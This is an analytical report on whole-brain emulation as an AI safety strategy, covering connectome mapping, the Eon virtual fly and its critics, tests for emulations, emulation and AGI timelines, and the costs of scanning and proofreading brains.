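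A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest piece mapped in full detail contains about 120,000 neurons, most of whose reconstructions still need proofreading, and current projects aim to map 2 to 3% of the brain. Models cover single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Recording neural activity is further behind. The best microscopes can take about 20 million measurements a second (a million neurons, 20 times each), whereas Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion, or 700 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will keep whole-brain recordings of mammals out of reach for the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, modellers would have to work out how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

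Researchers have simulated a network with about as many neurons as a human brain, but they did not reproduce a real brain's wiring. In the 2024 run on 14,000 chips, a team at Fudan University in China needed about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual neurons. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The run tested the computers, and would have been about as informative with a scan of a different person's brain.

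Real human wiring is available only for a one-cubic-millimetre sample of the temporal cortex. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and proofreaders have completed 104 of them.

### What a minimal brain emulation requires

Zanichelli and colleagues drew up seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. What they call a minimal brain emulation must be at or near the full emulation end of these scales. The last column below shows where the 2024 fly model falls on them.

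| Scale | Pure simulation | Demanding end | 2024 fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Invented | Complete, verified connectome | Nearly complete connectome |
| Extent | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Whole brain, no nerve cord |
| Cell types | One | Many, perhaps including non-neuronal cells | Neurons that excite and neurons that inhibit |
| Plasticity | Connections never change | Connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear | Connections never change |
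| Detail of each neuron | An abstract unit | Several compartments that behave differently | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several chemical systems that affect one another | None |
| Time resolution | None | Microseconds | Fine enough for spikes |

In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. This is largely why a hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same drop of sugar.

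The fly model would fail under any reasonable pass mark on each scale, whether or not an emulation needs microsecond resolution, because it has excellent wiring but is still at the simulation end for plasticity and neuromodulation. The Fudan simulation would fail on wiring as well. OpenWorm can represent neurons in much more detail, but scientists have measured so few of the worm's ion channels that the project had to borrow values from other species. Zanichelli and colleagues scored the published models on a longer list of features and found that none did well on all of them and that some features were missing from every model.

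Schons uses a shorter list: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulating chemicals, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. He too finds no model with all four.

### Why a brain with fixed connections can't learn

Plasticity is the missing feature that would matter most in a human emulation. A brain stores what it learns mainly by changing its synapses. Under one well-known rule, a connection gets stronger if the first neuron fires just before the second, and weaker if it fires just after. Over longer periods, neurons also grow new connections and prune old ones. If a modeller keeps all the connections constant, an experience sets off activity that dies away, and the network returns to its earlier state with no memory of the experience.

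A fly model's inability to learn is easy to overlook, because flies feed and groom by instinct and the model can still pass a test of either behaviour. A human emulation with fixed connections might manage a short conversation, if ongoing neural activity could hold the last few sentences in mind, but it would resemble a patient with severe amnesia. It could write itself notes and reread them, as some of these patients do. But it couldn't get better at a skill or come to know a colleague, so it couldn't do the years of safety research that proponents have in mind.

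A connectome shows an animal's synapses as they were when it died. Many different learning rules could have produced those synapses, so mapping more brains won't show which rules are right. To find out, researchers have to observe the same neurons in a living animal before and after it learns something. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, a lifetime is at least 100 to 1,000 times as long as the longest recording.

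### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video showed a virtual fly that walked toward food, paused to clean its antennae, and ate. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* described the fly's behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

The company gave a more modest account on 10 March, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined three existing pieces of work. One was the 2024 fly-brain model (Shiu had become Eon's head of engineering). The second was another group's model of the neurons that detect visual motion, and the third was NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints. They ran these in a loop, 15 milliseconds at a time:

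1. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae, and food activates taste neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the brain model.
3. Software reads a few output neurons. Two of them control steering, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses next.

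Most of what a viewer notices happens in the fourth step. The controllers had already been trained to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model didn't have to coordinate six legs. It only had to send commands to go forward, turn, groom or eat. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and a nerve cord that processes them. Eon used a handful of these neurons and left out the nerve cord.

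Eon's engineers also set by hand how strongly each output affected the body, choices the company calls "somewhat arbitrary". The vision model had so little effect on behaviour that the company describes its activity as "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Eon also says the demonstration doesn't prove that a fly's wiring is enough to reproduce its full range of behaviour.

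Neuroscientists objected mainly to the claim that Eon had uploaded a fly, because "uploaded" implies a faithful copy. Some also objected that Eon hadn't compared its model with a random network. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at Janelia, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to test this. Accounts of the training method also conflict. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the pieces with deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, but the company's own post describes connections chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation.

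Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told the same reporter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He and four others wrote the 2025 report whose criteria the fly fails to meet. The work is still useful as engineering, since researchers now have a loop in which they can replace each crude part with a better one. But it adds little evidence for emulation beyond what the 2024 brain model provided.

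### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), which presents a deliberately absurd model, a virtual fly with the brain of a worm.

The virtual body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. Brunton's team connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The signals then passed through a fixed model of the worm's 302-neuron connectome. An artificial neural network read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and set the forces on the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the leg movements of real flies.

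The sphinx walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole nervous system, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking like a fly. The trained network had learned to turn whatever activity the worm model supplied into walking. Brunton and her colleagues concluded that a model can behave like an animal without resembling it biologically.

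The journal eLife published the preprint with three reviews. The reviewers supported the warning but found gaps in the experiment. Brunton's team claimed that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's, but hadn't tested this. One reviewer asked them to try it, or to shuffle the worm's connections. The other two pointed out that worms wriggle in a regular rhythm, so the worm's circuit may have actually helped produce another rhythmic movement. The circuit might have done much worse at navigating by sight.

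The sphinx shows that nobody can tell from a video of realistic walking whether Eon's fly brain contributed anything. It doesn't prove that the brain contributed nothing, because the two systems worked differently. Eon's controllers took simple commands from the brain model, while the sphinx's network controlled every joint.

One reviewer also asked how the team would have known the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. Emulation researchers need an answer, because they won't know in advance which of their models are wrong.

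### How to tell an emulation from a convincing imitation

The easiest test, which the reviewers asked for, is to replace the connectome with a shuffled or random network of the same size, train everything else as before, and compare the results. If the simulated animal behaves just as well, its behavior does not depend on the real wiring. Any group with a working model could do this now.

Another test is to predict the activity of neurons in recordings that the modellers haven't seen. Google Research (2025) created a public benchmark for this, ZAPBench, from the zebrafish recordings. Predicting neural activity is a harder test than walking, but imitation can succeed here too. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks had none of the worm's biology built in, but the best of them predicted worm activity for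 up to about 20 seconds.

Interventions reveal more than comparisons of normal behaviour, because a model that has only learned to match that behaviour has no particular reason to fail like the original. Experimenters can silence the same neuron in the animal and in the model, and check whether both go wrong in the same way. For a human emulation, testers would also need to compare learning, by giving the model and living people the same new task and checking how each had changed days or weeks later. No current whole-brain model could be tested for learning in this way.

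Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard set of tests, and call for one that covers behaviour and responses to interventions as well as predicting activity. Eon says it is drafting its own framework for grading emulations. An independent standard would be more useful, because a company that sells uploads has an interest in making the standard easy to meet.

The problem will get worse with human brains. Suppose a company connected a crude model of a human brain to a language model, and trained the language model to turn the brain model's activity into speech. The combined system could talk fluently about its childhood even if the brain model contributed almost nothing, just as the worm contributed little to the walk. Anyone who trusted the system because it was "based on a human brain" would be trusting the language model.

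### When might a human emulation arrive?

Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, gives the most detailed recent timeline. He took up the subject hoping emulation would make AI safer, and has become less certain of that as AI has advanced. He expects a well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a fish larva, within three to eight years, or by about 2034 at the latest. If that succeeds, he guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s.

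His error bars on these guesses are very large. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the latter between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The late-2040s date also appears to assume generous funding. Schons introduces it as part of his "optimistic budgets and timelines", and he attaches a cost to each date, of probably about $100 million for the small animal, a billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human. He says that success depends on a concerted effort to industrialise the whole process, and he gives no date for emulation if the field carries on as it is, with a few hundred researchers in scattered laboratories. So the late 2040s is roughly when emulation might arrive with a big push. Someone who treats it as the default date, and then subtracts the years that a big push would save, counts the effect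 of the push twice.

Schons's forecast is for a generic emulation, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. He considers a person-specific emulation a further, more speculative step and doesn't date it. It is less clear whether the generic emulation could learn. In a critical memo, djbinder reads the forecast as describing a brain with fixed connections, but Schons lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation must have. If Schons is applying that definition strictly, his late-2040s emulation would be able to learn, and his date is more ambitious than djbinder assumes.

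Sandberg's 2014 paper made an earlier estimate by running a computer model many times with random guesses about future progress. In half of the runs, emulation arrived by 2064. Schons's date is more than 15 years earlier, but expectations haven't necessarily shifted by that much, because Sandberg's date is a median, while Schons's is an optimistic date whose error bars easily include 2064.

Schons's forecast of a human emulation in the late 2040s depends on someone having a fly or fish emulation by 2034 that passes tests like the ones above. If nobody does, the late 2040s will no longer be a reasonable hope. Even if the work is funded and everything goes as well as he thinks it could, a generic human emulation is still more than twenty years away.

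## How soon is too soon for AGI?

The answer depends on how long emulation will take. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, and his error bars add at least another twenty years, so 2048 and 2068 are reasonable dates to test.

### Calculating the required speed-up

In December 2026, an emulation due at the start of 2048 is 21 years away. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, which is 5.8 years away. To arrive by then, emulation would have to be developed about 3.6 times as fast (21 ÷ 5.8). If AGI comes in 2050, emulation arrives first without any speed-up. If emulation would otherwise take until 2068, it would have to be developed about 7 times as fast to arrive by October 2032, or about 1.8 times as fast to arrive by 2050.

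| AGI arrives | Years away | Speed-up if emulation is due in 2048 | Speed-up if emulation is due in 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | 21 | 41 |
| End of 2028 | 2 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| October 2032 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 7 |
| 2039 | 12 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2050 | 23 | None needed | 1.8 |
| 2065 | 38 | None needed | 1.1 |

These factors are minimums, because a big programme takes time to set up and emulations need time to do something useful before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI comes in October 2032 and the first two years pass at the present pace. That leaves 3.8 years to do 19 years of work, which raises the factor from 3.6 to 5. If the emulations also need a two-year head start on AGI, the factor rises to more than 10. Schons's date already assumes generous funding, so the factors in the 2048 column are speed-ups relative to a well-funded programme.

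When AGI is close, small changes in its date have a large effect on the required speed-up. Moving it from two years away to one doubles the required speed-up, while moving it from 23 years away to 22 hardly matters. Among speakers at the 2023 workshop, David Dalrymple planned for AI timelines of ten years, while Lisa Thiergart had cut her estimate for dangerous AI from ten years to five, according to Foresight Institute. For an emulation due in 2048, Thiergart's change would have raised the required speed-up from about 2.5 to about 5.

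### What forecasters mean by AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the longest of the prominent forecasts, made by a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a median of 2047.

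Metaculus's definition of general AI requires a system to pass a long conversation test with suspicious judges and assemble a model car, so it includes robotic skills that the panel's definition leaves out. Metaculus forecasters still expect such a system much earlier than the panel expects AGI.

The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that became known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts several milestones, and the earliest is often mistaken for AGI:

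- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that such a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the milestone that counts as AGI.

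A company with an automated coder might still need people to choose its experiments, and the rest of the economy would still need people for most other work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its forecasts much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. These forecasts describe how soon AGI could come if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

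Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) adds that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments take the subject seriously. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

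Recent progress favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress. For example, in the panel's survey, experts and superforecasters gave median predictions of about three and a half hours for the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

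But predicting benchmarks well over 18 months doesn't guarantee success at predicting AGI, and the forecasters with short timelines have changed their minds a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2030 by the end of 2020. Changes to the group's model can affect its forecasts as much as changes in the world. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model moved the median for full coding automation by three to five years. A four-year error is the difference between AGI in two years, which would require a 10.5-fold speed-up, and AGI in six, which would require a 3.5-fold one.

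### The trends behind the short forecasts

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

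The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar trend. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the index was growing by 15 points a year. Five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so this rate implies a doubling about every four months. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on tasks that a computer can mark.

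AI does worse where success is harder to check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test of AI abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

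In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says the famous charts of how long a task AI can complete are badly misleading about real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes tasks for their own researchers, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

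A gap that large would not delay AGI by much if real-world performance improved as fast as benchmark scores. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam's more important claim is that real-world performance is improving far more slowly. OpenAI's figures for longer tasks give him only partial support. From March to October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. That is slower than METR's trend but still fast. The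 length of task they can complete 80% of the time could be growing much more slowly, because agents have to become reliable as well as capable.

The evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration from AI by November. The acceleration matters for timelines because faster AI research would produce better AI researchers,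 which could speed up the research again.

The finding has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but lacked confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

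The trends make AGI before 2030 plausible enough that nobody should plan on having twenty years. They don't justify confidence that it will arrive in 2027, because these measures are worst at capturing the abilities AI still lacks. The panel's median of 2050 comes from a survey in April and May, before METR's work at Anthropic, and the panelists would probably give earlier dates now.

### Using probabilities instead of single dates

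Nobody knows when emulation or AGI will arrive, so a better calculation uses the whole range of possible dates. If emulation needs *E* more years at the present pace, AGI is *A* years away, and work on emulation speeds up by a factor of *s*, then emulation comes first when *E*/*s* is less than *A*. The chance of this is the sum, over all possible values of *E*, of the probability of that value times the probability that *A* is greater than *E*/*s*.

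The panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100, combined with its conditional dates, gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation gives the chances for other years.

For comparison, consider someone with much shorter timelines, who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues. This person's other probabilities are invented for illustration: 80% by spring 2032, 90% by mid-2037, 95% by 2048 and 97% by 2068. The table shows how likely emulation is to come first on each view.

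| Emulation due at the present pace | Speed-up | Panel's view | Short-timeline view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | None | 64% | 5% |
| 2048 | Twofold | 83% | 10% |
| 2048 | Fourfold | 91% | 20% |
| 2068 | None | 38% | 3% |
| 2068 | Twofold | 65% | 5% |
| 2068 | Fourfold | 83% | 10% |

Someone who considers 2048 and 2068 equally likely can average the two results. Doubling the pace then raises the chance that emulation comes first from about 51% to about 74% on the panel's view, and from 4% to 7.5% on the short-timeline view.

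The benefit of a push is the difference between its row and the row with no speed-up. The percentages in the panel's column are higher than that benefit because they also include futures in which emulation would have come first anyway, and futures with no AGI this century.

The calculation also leaves out the connection between the two dates. Better AI tools would probably speed up the development of both technologies, and a war or economic collapse could delay both.

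### Why the strategy has a window

Speeding up emulation changes whether it arrives before AGI only if AGI comes after the accelerated date for emulation and before the date when emulation would have arrived anyway. For example, if emulation would otherwise arrive in 2048 and a push doubles the pace of progress, the order changes only if AGI arrives between mid-2037 and 2048.

AGI timelines are therefore "ultra-short" if AGI will arrive before the push can deliver emulations and give them time to be useful. For a push that doubles the pace, AGI in 2035 is too soon, although few people would call nine years ultra-short. A fourfold push could deliver an emulation due in 2048 by spring 2032, which would leave the emulations more than three years to work before AGI arrived in 2035. So the workshop's first condition can't be judged separately from its second.

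The late end of the window is less strict. If emulations arrived in 2040 instead of 2048, they would have eight more years to work on safety even if AGI didn't come until 2060. But AI developers would also have decades to solve the control problem by other means, and a later push for emulation could use better microscopes and cheaper computers. This weakens the case for spending a lot of money on emulation now, though emulation might still be useful.

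Uncertainty about when emulation will arrive makes the window hard to aim for. If emulation is due in 2068, doubling the pace gives a window from mid-2047 to 2068, which overlaps with the window for a 2048 emulation by only about six months. So an AGI date in the early 2040s could be ideal for the strategy or much too soon, depending on whether Schons's optimistic date is right.

### Betting on a long wait for AGI

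Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, has an answer for people who think AGI is probably very close. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), he starts from an argument by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending, the efficiency of their chips and the quality of their algorithms, and Aschenbrenner expected the combined effect to multiply the effective computing power behind AI more than ten-billion-fold over the decade.

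Much of this growth can happen only once. A company that has gone from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion can't repeat the increase, because the world economy isn't big enough. Chip designers also run out of easy gains once they have specialised chips for AI. Aschenbrenner thought that if this burst of growth didn't produce AGI by about the early 2030s, AGI could be a long way off. Koene concludes that anyone who wants to hedge against the possibility that scaling fails should work on emulation now.

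The argument makes sense as a way of choosing where to direct effort. For the person with short timelines, if emulation is due in 2048, doubling the pace improves the chance that emulation comes first by only 5 percentage points. But most of the failures are in futures where AGI arrives before spring 2032, too early for a push of that size to make a difference. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the push raises the chance from 25% to 50%. Someone who is 80% sure that AGI is coming too soon can still reasonably work on speeding up emulation for the other 20% of cases.

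It is less clear whether the work has to start immediately. Suppose emulation is due in 2048 at its present pace, and funders wait five years to see whether scaling fails. If AGI comes in 2045, waiting raises the required speed-up only from 1.17 times to 1.23 times. If AGI comes in 2038, waiting raises it from 1.9 times to 2.7 times. So the case for starting now depends mainly on AGI arriving in the 2030s, after scaling has slowed but before a later programme could catch up. The case is also stronger if some of the work, such as building microscopes and training specialists, takes a long time whatever the budget.

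Koene recommends emulation research as a hedge partly because he expects that, if scaling fails, AGI may depend on insights from the human brain, which the research could provide. If he is right, the research could bring AGI sooner and so weaken the safety case for the hedge, which depends on AGI taking a long time.

The evidence since 2024 has made the long wait less likely without ruling it out. METR's time horizons were still growing exponentially in November 2026, but Aschenbrenner didn't expect progress to slow until the early 2030s, so this growth doesn't contradict him. He also called algorithms the most uncertain part of his forecast. If AI can automate the search for better algorithms, progress may continue after spending levels off. A deliberate pause could also cause a long wait, even if scaling works.

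### What would settle the question

The clearest sign that AGI is too close would be a leading company running its AI research without depending on human researchers, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027. An earlier warning would be progress on work that AI now does badly. For example, METR's staff might start using tests designed by AI, or agents might complete most of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, up from 35% in October. Another warning would be a METR finding that all developers together, not just Anthropic, were progressing at twice the old rate.

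If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that will count against the shortest forecasts, but a delay of a year or two would still leave far too little time to develop emulation before AGI. Stronger evidence that there is enough time would be several years in which AI got better at coding but made little progress on judgment, or a slowdown in AI spending that better algorithms didn't make up for. If emulation is due in 2048, AGI before spring 2032 would come too soon even for a fourfold speedup begun now. Reaching that date without AGI would rule out this possibility.

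Whether AGI comes too soon depends as much on progress in emulation as on progress in AI. If researchers produce a well-tested emulation of a fly or a young fish by 2030, four years before Schons's latest date, AGI in the late 2030s may be late enough for the strategy to work. If they still have none in 2034, even AGI in the mid-2040s may be too soon.

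## How much could a concerted effort speed up emulation?

A concerted effort could make brain mapping many times faster and cheaper than it was a few years ago. It would help much less with the rest of the work, such as learning how neurons behave in a living mammal and testing whether a model is right. With enough money, researchers could perhaps double the overall pace. Bringing an emulation forward from the late 2040s to 2032 would require going about 3.6 times as fast, and there is little evidence that more funding could achieve this.

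The answer also depends on the starting point, because Schons's late-2040s date already assumes generous funding. Sandberg's 2014 model gave a median of 2064, which is 37 years away, whereas 2048 is 21 years away. If 2064 were the date without a big push and 2048 the date with one, the push would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is only a rough guide, because Sandberg and Schons made their forecasts twelve years apart and by different methods.

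### What sets the pace at each step

| Step | What sets the pace | Could money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the brain | Chemistry | Hardly, but it is already quick |
| Slicing or expanding the tissue | Chemistry, and the number of machines | Yes, by processing many pieces at once |
| Imaging | The number and speed of microscopes | Yes, almost in proportion |
| Tracing and proofreading | Software | Yes, through better tools |
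| Recording living brains | Physical limits on seeing into tissue | In flies and fish, but much less in mammals |
| Fitting the functional model | Missing data on how neurons respond and learn | Partly |
| Validating | How long animals take to learn, and how many attempts fail | Only a little |

The early steps are slow mainly because brains are big. Expansion microscopy, for example, swells brain tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Technicians fix the tissue, cut it into slices less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, soak them in gel and let them swell in water to as much as 24 times their original width. Zanichelli and colleagues say the whole process takes four to five days. No laboratory can speed up the gel steps, but a large one could process thousands of slices at the same time.

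Imaging is the step that more money would speed up most directly. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and capture up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in short bursts. Over months of operation they average only 100 to 200 million a second, because operators have to change samples and repair the machines. Twenty microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, and forty would need about two. Better automation could also help a great deal, since the machines now average less than 6% of their top speed.

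### The falling cost of tracing neurons

The best evidence of acceleration comes from the next step, tracing and proofreading. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron at today's prices. Schons puts the cost in recent projects on small animals at about $100. The cost has therefore fallen 165-fold in almost four decades, halving roughly every five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report by Zanichelli and his co-authors, includes a projection of about $1 per neuron by 2030. To reach that, the cost would have to halve about every nine months.

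Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, so the $100 figure doesn't apply to mice. A proofreader can correct a fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes but may need 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, which has far more branches.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons's summary, the work would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. (Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", which makes sense only as a minimum.) Three years later, Schons believes a project could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

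Much of the difference comes from PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that Google Research released in May 2025. Older software often breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons together. PATHFINDER proposes many ways of assembling the pieces, and a second neural network, trained on thousands of examples that people had checked, uses a larger area to check whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. Its developers reported that it let proofreaders cover 84 times as much tissue per hour.

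If proofreading a whole mouse brain became 84 times cheaper, Wellcome's estimate for it would fall from $7–21 billion to about $83–250 million. If the price of imaging stayed the same, the total would be about $280–550 million, 25 to 39 times less than before. Another calculation gives a similar cost for proofreading. Schons reports a speed of about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour for PATHFINDER. If one proofreader can cover that much tissue with its help, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 750 people working full time for five years. At $10 an hour, a typical rate for outsourced proofreading, that would cost $74 million.

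These calculations assume that PATHFINDER works as well across a whole brain as in its developers' tests. The 84-fold figure comes from a preprint and from unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues say others still need to confirm it on different data. Results from other tools are more modest. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained software on corrections that people had made to the male fly connectome, and estimated that it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading task at a fifth of the cost. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of the fly's connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points, so many small fragments must remain unattached. Another tool, *Probe-EM* (2026), needs no training on new data and cut manual proofreading time by a third.

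Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and each later one tens of millions, because the first project has to buy microscopes that later projects can reuse. Near the start of his essay he also gives a figure of $100 million, which is best read as a round number for the scale of the project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing "~$100M+". A funder should budget perhaps $200–300 million for the first mouse, and should not expect the lower price of later ones until the equipment exists.

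### Neurons that identify themselves

E11 Bio, a research non-profit, wants to avoid most proofreading by labelling the neurons. Its researchers use viruses to carry genes into the living brain, where each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins. After the animal dies, technicians stain the proteins in different colours. If software loses track of a neuron where a slice is damaged, it can look for the same combination of colours on the other side of the damage.

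Twenty-five markers, each present or absent, give about 33.5 million combinations, or barcodes. In a mouse brain, about two neurons would share each barcode, and they would usually be far enough apart to distinguish by position. In a human brain, more than 2,000 neurons would share each barcode, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would be connected to another with the same barcode. This compares well with the error rates of current tracing methods.

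The harder problem is getting a barcode into every cell. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and the proteins must then spread evenly to the ends of each neuron's branches. The method also requires genetic treatment before death, which researchers can do in mice. A human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain, so even if the method works well in mice, it might not be usable for the person a safety project wanted to copy.

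### Why estimates for scanning a human brain differ so much

Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain run from about $4 billion to about $100 billion, mainly because they assume different microscopes.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If one electron microscope would take 80 years to image a mouse brain, it would take about 192,000 years to image a human one. To finish in five years, a project would need more than 38,000 microscopes. At $2.5 million each, towards the low end of current prices, they would cost about $96 billion. Schons also arrives at about $100 billion, by multiplying the cost of a first mouse connectome by roughly a thousand. He assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, and estimates that later human scans would cost tens of billions.

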